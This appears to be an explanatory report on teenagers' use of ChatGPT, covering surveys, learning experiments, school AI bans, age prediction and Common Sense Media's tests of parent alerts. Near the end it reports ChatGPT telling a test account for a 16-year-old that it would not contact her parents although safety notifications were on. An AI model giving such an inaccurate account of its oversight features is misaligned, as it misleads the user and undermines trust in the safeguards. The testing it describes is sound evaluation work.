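Surveys can show how teenagers use chatbots without relying on company data. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. About 64% said they used chatbots, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives the share of all teenagers surveyed who had used chatbots for each purpose. The last column of the table below divides those shares by 64% to estimate how common each use is among teenagers who use chatbots.

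| Purpose | Share of all US teens | Estimated share of teen chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | 89% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 84% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 73% |
| Emotional support | 12% | 19% |

The estimate for information alone almost matches OpenAI's figure, which makes "nearly 9 in 10" believable as a count of people. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked whether teenagers had ever used any chatbot in these ways, while OpenAI counted one week of ChatGPT use. But the same teenagers often used chatbots in several of these ways. Nearly three-quarters of chatbot users had used one for fun, which is harmless in itself, and about one in five had sought emotional support. Worthwhile use is therefore common, but teenagers who use chatbots in worthwhile ways may also use them in riskier ones.

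Common Sense Media found much more use of AI for company. Ortutay reported that, in the group's 2025 study, more than 70% of American teenagers had used chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly. Common Sense Media also said in May 2026 that nearly a third of teenagers found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends.

The 12% and 70% figures differ at least partly because they come from different questions. A teenager who role-plays with a fictional character for fun may count as using a companion but would probably not describe this as emotional support. Neither figure is specific to ChatGPT.

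Both organisations depend on what teenagers are willing to report. Pew recruited its respondents through their parents, according to EMARKETER, a market-research firm, and covered only teenagers who live with their parents. Some respondents may have been reluctant to mention using a chatbot for emotional support.

Many users are also under 13, and OpenAI's case for teen access does not cover them. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT.

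### Is ChatGPT like the internet?

The comparison with the internet and search engines is apt in some ways. Like them, ChatGPT can help with almost any school subject, and many adults use it at work. Banning teenagers from it until 18 would deprive them of useful help, especially those with nobody at home to ask. Racquel Gibson, a mathematics teacher in Miami whom OpenAI quoted in August, argued that AI can help fill that gap.

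The comparison is weaker when the conversation becomes personal. Suppose a 14-year-old types "nobody at my school likes me". A search engine gives her a choice of pages that other people wrote for a general audience. ChatGPT replies to her directly, may draw on earlier chats, and uses a tone she can adjust. She can also keep the conversation going for as long as she likes.

Teenagers treat the tone of a refusal as a sign of whether an AI system is worth confiding in, according to *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, a Tech Policy Press commentary by people who test AI models for harm to young people. In August, Torney and Radesky pointed out that teenagers can make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, and argued that such a voice can affect them emotionally even if ChatGPT never claims to have feelings.

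OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere that ChatGPT differs from a search engine in this way. Altman said in 2025 that "emotional overreliance" on the technology was "really common" among young people, Ortutay reported. The company's rules for under-18s forbid ChatGPT from presenting itself as more important than a teenager's family and friends, according to Fox Business.

Critics instead compare chatbots with social media, which also reached teenagers early. Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general who sits on the board of Common Sense Media, warned in the Institute's launch announcement that society risks repeating with AI the mistakes it made with social media. Geo News reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. The case for early access looks much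 weaker if ChatGPT is more like Instagram than a search engine.

Neither comparison fits completely. ChatGPT has no feed of other teenagers' posts, and for homework it resembles a search engine or a tutor. But for a lonely teenager late at night, it can be more personal than a search engine or a feed. Which comparison fits better depends on how teenagers divide their time between these uses, and OpenAI has not published that data.

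The history of the internet also includes a middle course between full access and none. Many children in the 1990s first went online on a shared family computer or in a school computer room, with an adult nearby. They gained experience with the internet years before they had a private device.

### Does preparation require a personal account?

OpenAI's premise is that teenagers who first use AI at 18 will be less prepared than those who start earlier. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so its users who are now older than 22 all started as adults, and many of them learned to use it well. This is some evidence against a strong version of the premise, although people who start earlier may still do better.

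Some of OpenAI's other publications put more weight on teaching than the July post did. *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* compares access to AI with the spread of literacy in the twentieth century, which it says required both printed text and trained teachers. *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) calls for broad access at home and at school, and for education that prepares parents and teachers to guide teenagers.

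Lessons could provide much of the preparation. Karim Meghji, who heads CodeAI, an education partner of OpenAI, says students should understand how AI works, catch its mistakes and know when to stop trusting it. A teacher can demonstrate this on a single classroom account and point out mistakes that a student working alone would accept.

But practice probably matters too. Students may learn to check a chatbot's answers only after one has misled them on work they cared about. Some projects also take more time than a lesson allows. OpenAI described three students in Virginia who used AI while building a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to search for earthquake survivors. It also described Crystal Yang in Texas, who used ChatGPT to develop audio games for blind students. Her platform has reached 200,000 users.

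These projects show that a few teenagers can do impressive work with AI, but OpenAI selected them, so they don't show what a typical teenager gains. The same limit applies to the July post's example of Oriana McKenzie, a student who credited ChatGPT with helping her come first in her high school class.

In the July post, OpenAI cited no study comparing teenagers who started using AI early with those who started later. A researcher could give some classes lessons with a school-managed chatbot and others the same lessons plus personal accounts, then test both groups after a year on how well they spot errors and judge when to use AI. If the groups did equally well, preparation would be a weak reason for giving teenagers personal accounts.

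### What would count as safe enough?

Even if early personal use is valuable, OpenAI's conclusion that teens should have access depends on the protections. The July post describes many of them but sets no standard for "safe enough". In October the Youth AI Safety Institute judged that ChatGPT for Teens fell short of the institute's own standard, a finding OpenAI disputes.

The strength of OpenAI's case also depends on what teenagers would do if it closed their accounts. Even a small risk of serious harm may look too high compared with using no chatbot, but many teenagers would not give up chatbots. Some would switch to a competitor. In the Pew survey, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% used Google's Gemini and 20% used Meta AI, according to Scientific American. Others would claim to be adults to keep using ChatGPT, and might lose the teen protections.

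The best argument for keeping teen accounts open may be that imperfect protections could still be better than none, though OpenAI did not make this argument in the July post. But every company could use it to avoid being the first to act. It is also a better reason to protect teenagers who already use ChatGPT than to attract those who don't.

### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI benefits if teenagers use ChatGPT, because those who learn to study and write with it may keep using it as adults, and some will pay for it. Marketers already think of teenagers as future customers. EMARKETER advises clients to use ChatGPT's share among teenagers as a guide to what "the next generation of consumers" expects, and to cite it when planning youth marketing budgets.

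OpenAI's financial interest in teenage users is a good reason to ask for better evidence, particularly when OpenAI chooses which figures to publish and outsiders cannot check them. Its case for teen access could still be right, since teenagers could benefit from AI while OpenAI profits from them.

One of OpenAI's critics, the Youth AI Safety Institute, receives money from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and from the OpenAI Foundation. The Institute says it has full editorial independence. It gave ChatGPT its worst rating, which suggests that the OpenAI Foundation's money did not soften its judgement.

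OpenAI's commitment to put safety first can be tested when safety and growth conflict. On 7 October the Institute called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. The same day, OpenAI announced a tool for planning college applications, flashcards and quizzes for teenagers. The announcement does not prove that OpenAI broke its commitment, because OpenAI rejects the Institute's findings. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing its own measurements of how often the protections fail.

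### Other policies on teen access

**Common Sense Media wants teenagers to have no access until the product passes independent tests.** It does not object to teen versions of chatbots in principle. Torney and Radesky called separate versions for minors "the right direction" before they had tested OpenAI's. Their organisation argues that a company should have to show its product is safe, because the company decides when to release it and knows the most about it. A bad response in a crisis may lead to a teenager's death, which is a much greater harm than losing some help with homework for a few months.

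The Institute models its work on crash tests for cars, but US manufacturers can sell a car with a poor crash rating if it meets the legal minimum. The Institute goes further and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the chatbot improves, which is closer to how governments approve medicines. ChatGPT also changes much more often than a car or a drug, so testers would have to repeat their work after each major update.

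One option is to bar minors from companion-style chat. Character.AI, the service Megan Garcia's son had used, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It kept other features for them, such as making videos and stories. The policy removes open-ended conversation, which is the main difference between a chatbot and a search engine.

That approach would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because teenagers ask about algebra and loneliness in the same chat window. OpenAI could offer them a narrower product for studying, or have ChatGPT decline personal conversations. But Tech Policy Press warned that a blunt refusal may leave a teenager feeling shut out just after disclosing a problem.

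Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. A company that doesn't know how its product affects adolescents can reasonably decline to offer it to them, and an age limit of 18 means it doesn't have to judge how mature each teenager is. Anthropic does let other organisations build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, so its policy allows some teen use.

Gizmodo reported that 3% of teenagers in the Pew survey said they used Claude, so its age limit does not keep all of them out. Claude is also less well known than ChatGPT, so the low figure is not proof that the limit works. OpenAI would lose far more users under an adults-only rule than Anthropic does.

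Under **supervised access**, teenagers would use AI with a teacher or parent who can correct mistakes and notice when a conversation goes wrong. OpenAI partly accepts the case for this. In August it wrote that educators should stay in control of AI in classrooms, but it designed ChatGPT for Teens for use outside classrooms, where a teenager is more likely to be alone. Supervision takes time, and the teenagers who most need help with homework may be those whose parents have the least time to give. Teenagers may also avoid asking about health or sex while an adult is watching.

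Better evidence could change the balance between these policies:

| Policy | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Access now, with safeguards (OpenAI) | Independent tests in which the protections work reliably, and gains in skill among teens with accounts | Frequent failures in crises, or worse wellbeing among teens randomly given access |
| No access until tests are passed (Common Sense Media) | Companies fix serious faults faster when they would otherwise lose teen users | Most excluded teens move to products with weaker protections |
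| No companion-style chat (Character.AI) | Harm occurs mainly in long, personal conversations | Teens who lose such chats also lose support they cannot find elsewhere |
| Adults only (Anthropic) | Serious harm persists even when the protections work, and age checks keep most teens out | Teens easily get in as adults, or people who start at 18 remain behind |
| Supervised access | Students who use AI only in lessons judge its answers as well as those with their own accounts | Students with their own accounts do clearly better, especially those with little help at home |

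OpenAI makes the same argument for everyone from 13 to 17, but the need to prepare is most urgent for the oldest teenagers. A 17-year-old may be months away from a job or university course that involves AI, while a 13-year-old has five years to learn. A company could instead start 13-year-olds with supervised use or study tools and give them the full chatbot at 16, which would still leave two years of practice before adulthood.

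## Does ChatGPT help teenagers learn?

ChatGPT can help teenagers learn if they use it to explain a topic or guide their practice, but the gains in experiments with school-age students have been inconsistent and often small. Students who let a chatbot do the work for them can end up worse at doing it alone. OpenAI's evidence for Study Mode, its main learning feature, comes from college students and shows a clear gain in only one of two subjects.

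### One algebra problem, answered both ways

Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. In an ordinary chat, it will probably multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, collect the terms and give the answer, x = 17. She can copy the working into her homework without understanding it.

In Study Mode, ChatGPT might first ask what she would do with the bracket. If she writes 3x − 4, it can point out that the 3 multiplies both terms and let her try again. Once she gets 17, it might ask her to check it in both sides of the equation (each comes to 39) or give her a similar equation. This takes longer, but she does the algebra herself and sees that she had misunderstood brackets.

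OpenAI worked with teachers and scientists to write the instructions behind Study Mode, which tell ChatGPT to guide students and check their understanding. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said this approach let it make improvements quickly but led to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". OpenAI built the mode with college students in mind. Users can turn it on and off during a conversation, so a student who tires of the questions can switch it off and ask for the answer.

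The setting for parents introduced in July only controls whether a new chat starts in Study Mode. OpenAI did not say in its July post that it had stopped teenagers from turning Study Mode off when their parents have chosen it.

The study hours added in August also open new chats in Study Mode, but on a schedule. If a family chooses Monday to Thursday from four to six, a chat started at five on those days opens in Study Mode, while one started at eight opens as usual. This suits a teenager who does homework at regular times, but it doesn't cover an essay started at nine the night before it is due. The homework reminder could still appear then, because it depends on what the teenager asks for, not the time. OpenAI gave no figure at the launch for how often the reminder recognises a shortcut.

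### The "early evaluation" behind OpenAI's claim

In both its July and August posts, OpenAI wrote that early evaluation of "tools like Study Mode" had shown promising gains in student performance, but it did not describe the evaluation. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), published in March, used almost the same words about a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics.

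OpenAI assigned the students to three groups. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The other two groups each had a slightly different version of Study Mode. Study sessions were meant to last 40 minutes, but some students used the tool much less than others.

In microeconomics, students with access to Study Mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. If the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the Study Mode groups would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, OpenAI could not distinguish the Study Mode groups' results from the control group's. It reported that technical and onboarding problems had reduced some students' time with Study Mode.

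OpenAI counted everyone it had offered Study Mode, including those who barely used it. This is sensible because it measures what happens when a school or parent provides the tool but cannot make students use it. But the March post is a summary, written while the analysis was "still underway". It reports only the exams that followed the sessions, although OpenAI itself wrote that what mattered was whether the gains would last.

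OpenAI compared Study Mode with studying without AI, but most teenagers with a linked account already have ordinary ChatGPT. A parent deciding whether to turn on Study Mode needs to know whether it works better than ordinary ChatGPT. And college students have chosen their subject and are used to studying alone, so they may put up with guiding questions that a 14-year-old would skip.

A larger project may give parents more information. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, an education research group, to study nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia over several months.

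### What 52 studies can and cannot tell us

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each pooled the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws in them that peer review had missed. Pooling weak studies does not make their results reliable, so the choice of which studies to include matters.

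Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers for Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published on 10 November. Only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect, usually because the researchers had randomly assigned people to use AI or not. Of these, 42 studied tools for students, and much of that evidence came from colleges. The reviewers may have missed some good studies, because the collection consists mostly of preprints and an AI model did part of the screening.

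They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material, practise or get feedback than when they use it to produce work. Neither use consistently improved learning. Students often enjoyed working with AI even when they learned no more from it.

Google's charitable arm helped pay for the review, and SCALE is OpenAI's partner in the Estonian research, but neither connection seems to have led to a favorable result.

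### Better practice, worse exams

The clearest warning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested nearly 1,000 high school students in mathematics in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Students had four 90-minute sessions and later took an exam without AI.

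Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, which had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm but did not raise exam results. The table shows these percentages as marks, using an invented control-group average of 30 out of 100 for both practice and the exam.

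| Group | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | About 30 |

A parent who saw only the practice marks would think both chatbots had worked very well. Bastani and colleagues attribute the drop to students using GPT Base as a "crutch", asking it for solutions instead of working them out. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but students can still copy their answers.

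The result also does not show that ordinary chatbots always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates learned an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without standard AI tools. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without AI, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. They still did better a week later. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations improved more in later, unaided writing. But students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated anyway.

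### Does a tutor that withholds answers do better?

Study Mode is based on the idea that a chatbot teaches better when it guides students towards an answer. The largest recent test of a similar tool in American schools gives this idea weak support. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, to practise mathematics on the same platform with or without an AI tutor. The tutor avoided giving direct answers. The platform already had videos, feedback and worked solutions, so any difference between the groups should come from the tutor.

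The researchers also required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and let others proceed more freely. The requirement gives students a reason to learn from the tutor, because they still have to solve the next question themselves.

During practice, students with the tutor completed fewer questions but were more accurate on the ones they tried and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Overall, the tutor did not improve scores on a short test about a week later. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on one question of a type they had practised. They did no better on the equivalent question from a topic they had not practised.

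Three points means three more correct answers from every hundred students. The result was only marginally significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value". But the trial involved practice in a single class period, and a term of regular use could have a different effect.

One small trial tested Study Mode itself on teenagers. Kao, Grant and Woltering (2025), in *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms*, assigned 90 tenth-graders at a Taiwanese high school to science activities with Study Mode, similar activities with feedback from classmates, or neither. Students who used Study Mode improved more in scientific argument and critical thinking than both other groups. They became no better at planning and monitoring their own learning, a habit OpenAI hopes the mode will build. No group used ordinary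 ChatGPT, so the trial, like OpenAI's own evaluation, leaves open whether Study Mode helps students learn more than ordinary ChatGPT does.

Two other experiments in the Stanford review did compare chatbot designs, and neither found that extra guidance improved learning. Among 199 American college students, those who got an immediate answer with an explanation scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. Among 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about study strategies or the usefulness of the subject produced no more learning than standard ChatGPT. The successful tutor in Turkey relied on guidance from teachers who knew the material, as Walker and colleagues point out, so the content of a hint may matter more than whether the chatbot holds back the answer.

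The largest gain among younger students came in a trial where teachers were in charge of the lessons. Google's LearnLM team and a partner, Fab AI, randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either to carry on as usual or to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students using it worked in pairs on goals their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, and students already strong in mathematics gained most. Google was testing its own product. The lessons also differed from normal ones in several ways, so the chatbot may account for only part of the gain.

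### What students do when nobody assigns the tool

Researchers decide how students get help in an experiment, but at home a teenager can ignore the tutor or ask for the answer. Many students appear to do one or the other.

Khanmigo is a tutor that Khan Academy, an education charity, built on OpenAI's technology. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students with access to it over two school years. The students attended 18 middle schools in Tennessee, according to LA School Report. Almost all (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

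The July switch and study hours make teenagers more likely to start in Study Mode, but a teenager who replies "idk" to every question will not learn much from it.

Data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggest the opposite problem, copying. In a study included in the Stanford review, Rismanchian and colleagues compared word-based problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph-based ones, which they cannot. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on word-based problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of answering word-based problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph-based ones. For a student who used to get 80% right, that would mean a drop to about 75%. The researchers did not see who used ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why students would do worse only on the problems that are easy to paste.

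Teenagers may also misjudge what helps them learn. In an experiment in England with 344 students aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered it better than those who used only the chatbot. Yet the students preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. When teenagers say ChatGPT helps with their schoolwork, that is therefore weak evidence that they are learning.

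### The school bans in New York City and Los Angeles

In early September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City's rules depend on age, while those in Los Angeles apply to everyone.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to 8th grade | All students |
| Length | One year, 2026–27 | The 2026–27 school year |
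| High schools | AI lessons twice a year and pilots in a small number of classrooms | Same restriction as younger students |
| Reason given | Children need teachers, classmates and hard problems to work on alone | The district is writing new AI guidelines |

The NYC Mayor's Office (2026) announced that New York's moratorium covers two-thirds of the city's public school students. It applies to all student-facing software with generative AI, including companion chatbots, according to CBS News' *NYC officials ban AI in the classroom until high school*. Citing a leaked presentation, Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that students with disabilities and English learners could keep using assistive technology.

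The Los Angeles school district blocked all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets, Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The decision surprised parents and the school board. In *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*, Sunil (2026) gives the new guidelines as context for the decision. The district had launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed, according to Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*.

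Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office). This is close to right. The Sierra Leone trial is the kind of company research he excluded. The Tennessee tutoring trial had funding from foundations and Canadian research councils, but its one favourable test result was small and uncertain. This lack of proven benefit doesn't show that AI harms these students. The Turkish experiment did find harm, but it involved high school students using a chatbot with no safeguards.

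The bans and ChatGPT for Teens also overlap less than they might seem to. Most of the children covered in New York are under 13, too young for ChatGPT anyway. The districts have restricted use at school, where they have control and teachers can supervise. A 15-year-old in Los Angeles cannot open ChatGPT on her school laptop but can still use it on her phone at home, where copying is easiest and no teacher can see whether she is asking for an explanation or an answer.

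New York could use its high school pilots to produce some of the missing evidence. If more classes volunteer than it can include, it could choose among them at random, then give every class that volunteered the same exam without AI at the end of the year.

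## How many teenagers do the protections reach, and do they work in tests?

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many teenagers have linked accounts, so people outside the company cannot tell how many parents a ban notice could reach. ChatGPT's built-in teen protections reach more teenagers because they apply to any account that OpenAI recognises as a teenager's, linked or not. In the most detailed outside test, from October 2026, only some protections worked. Alerts to parents about self-harm and eating disorders arrived for two heavily used accounts but for none of the new ones. The testers did not try to trigger a ban notice.

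### How many parents could a ban notice reach?

A parent can receive a ban notice only if the teenager was logged in, OpenAI treated the account as a teenager's, and the family had linked accounts before the ban. A logged-out teenager has no account to ban or link. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, Torney and Radesky asked how many parents and teens had linked accounts, and how well OpenAI was detecting teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. OpenAI does not appear to have answered with figures for linking or logged-out use.

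The only error rate for age prediction is second-hand. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* takes the 12% figure from the same Journal report. If the rate applied to all 100 million, about 12 million minors would have been using the adult version.

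The figure predates the August launch, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. But the rate could be higher among teenagers who claim to be adults. They most need age prediction, because OpenAI automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17. Stated age is also one of the signals the model uses, so a false birth date makes it more likely to classify them as adults.

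The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were put in the teen version and worried that proving their age would compromise their privacy, but no error rate for adults seems to be public. OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more borderline accounts as teenagers', but this would restrict more adults. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion users. If 1.1 billion of them are adults and the system wrongly flagged 2% of those adults (an invented rate), 22 million would land in the teen version.

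Those adults have a reason to complain and a way to correct the mistake. People whose accounts move into the teen version get an email and a prompt to verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. A 15-year-old in the adult version may be happy to stay there. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can complete the age check, so parents can't correct the mistake themselves.

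Suppose 1,000 teenagers each describe a serious plan for violence to ChatGPT. The table multiplies four shares to show how coverage shrinks. One is based on the reported 12% error rate for age prediction, and the other three are invented.

| Condition | Share who meet it | Still covered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The teenager is logged in | 80% (invented) | 800 |
| OpenAI treats the account as a teenager's | 88% (reported) | 704 |
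| The family has linked accounts | 20% (invented) | 141 |
| OpenAI detects the plan and bans the account | 70% (invented) | 99 |

Multiplying 0.80, 0.88, 0.20 and 0.70 gives about 0.10, so about one parent in ten would receive a notice, even though no single rate is below 20%. Perfect age prediction would raise the total only from 99 to 112 per 1,000. Doubling the share of families with linked accounts to 40% would raise it to 197, and a share of 5% would lower it to 25. The linking rate is therefore the most useful number OpenAI could publish about the reach of its notices.

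Even an accurate linking rate for all teenagers could be misleading. Families who link accounts may already talk more about what their children do online, and a teenager planning violence may be more likely than others to refuse an invitation or to unlink. OpenAI could clarify this by reporting how many of the teenagers it bans over violence have a linked parent.

In the same example, the protections built into ChatGPT for Teens would apply to 704 of the 1,000 teenagers. These protections limit what ChatGPT tells a teenager but do not involve an adult.

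### How well did age prediction work in a test?

Researchers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried to get adult accounts moved into the teen version. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, from several accounts that gave the user's age as 19. Posing as young adolescents, they wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually told ChatGPT they were 13.

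None of the accounts switched, though ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes ChatGPT discussing what people are like "at 13". A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume the teen protections were on.

OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. This caution is reasonable because an adult may write as a 13-year-old in a story or while preparing a lesson. A seven-day test also cannot show what the system would have done on the fourteenth day. But two weeks is a long wait for a teenager in trouble, and one who makes a new account after a ban could face the same wait again.

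OpenAI also said that users get some added content protections during the wait, though weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens, but the testers reported no visible change in safeguards. OpenAI could settle this by publishing which protections apply from the first day and letting users see whether they are on.

### How Common Sense Media ran its assessment

The age test was a small part of the Institute's October assessment. Its researchers ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. The first round ran from 13 July, the day OpenAI announced the ban notice, to 17 August. In the second round, from 25 August to 28 September, they confirmed that their accounts had the new features and repeated the same prompts.

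In the first round, the researchers used paid ChatGPT Plus accounts for invented 13-year-olds with a linked parent and invented 17-year-olds without one. The second round added free accounts and covered every age from 13 to 17, with and without a linked parent. The researchers mostly kept the default settings, except in specific tests of parental controls.

Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. Separately, a panel of four clinical experts judged the quality of the replies, with at least three reading each one.

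The design is careful, but the Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so a difference between the rounds might not come from the new teen features. All the testing used accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it left out voice mode, image generation, group chats and the settings for ChatGPT's tone. The Institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed, which matters more for judgements of quality than for a count of replies that named a hotline.

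The overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk" combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The most severe harms are rated unacceptable even if they are "infrequent". The Institute also expects a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. A chatbot can therefore handle most conversations well and still get the lowest rating. That is defensible when a missed crisis could be fatal, but it makes the rating little guide to how the chatbot handles ordinary uses such as homework.

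### Did the alerts reach parents?

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They played four teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and in all of them the testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges.

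No parent account received an alert. The table shows a different result for the accounts on which the Institute had run its general mental-health tests.

| Accounts | Prompts judged to need a crisis resource | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 541 of 990 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 251 of 450 | 2 | Both within an hour of testing on the topic |
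| More than a dozen new accounts | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 | – |

The two later alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, gave the general concern but not the time of the conversation. A parent who opened one the next morning would not know whether the child had written something ten minutes or ten hours before it arrived. OpenAI did not send either alert again as the test conversations continued.

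The Institute contrasted this with its earlier tests of mental-health apps made for teenagers, in which similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their operators expect conversations about distress, so they can respond to each one more readily. Still, the tests show that a fast warning is technically possible.

ChatGPT also told one test account, for a 16-year-old with a linked parent, that it would not contact her parents, even though safety notifications were on. The chatbot does not send the alerts itself, but few teenagers would see the difference. If OpenAI then alerted the parent, the teenager could feel deceived and might be less willing to ask for help again.

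Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) uses the number of alerts per prompt in its headline, which is a poor measure. Nearly half of the prompts did not call for a crisis resource, and a parent needs one timely warning about a crisis, not one for each of the other 251 prompts. By this measure, a company that sent a single alert immediately would look worse than one that sent ten alerts three days late.

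It would be more useful for the testers to record, for each crisis, whether the parent received any alert and how long after the first clear disclosure it arrived. By this measure, the new accounts did very badly and the account used after the launch did well. But two alerts on one account are too few to estimate how often the system works or how quickly alerts usually arrive.

### OpenAI's explanation

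OpenAI's main objection is that many of the new accounts were not ready to produce alerts. A spokesperson said "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded before activation" of the controls, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). While reviewing the draft, the company told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive notifications. It has since added this to a help page.

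OpenAI told Tech Times UK that the wait happens once, when a family first links accounts, and does not delay each alert. The company uses the time to check the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. It says it has committed to alerting parents in under an hour once the accounts are linked.

A one-time wait is a reasonable way to prevent a stranger from receiving alerts about a child. But the delay matters to a parent who links accounts because something worrying happened that evening. The testers' accounts already appeared linked when testing began, so a parent in the same position could think the alerts were working when they were not. OpenAI could avoid this by showing when alerts become active.

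The Institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It told Reuters that none produced a timely alert, Geo News reported. Fowler wrote that the failures extended "well beyond that window". OpenAI's explanation could therefore account for only some of the missing alerts.

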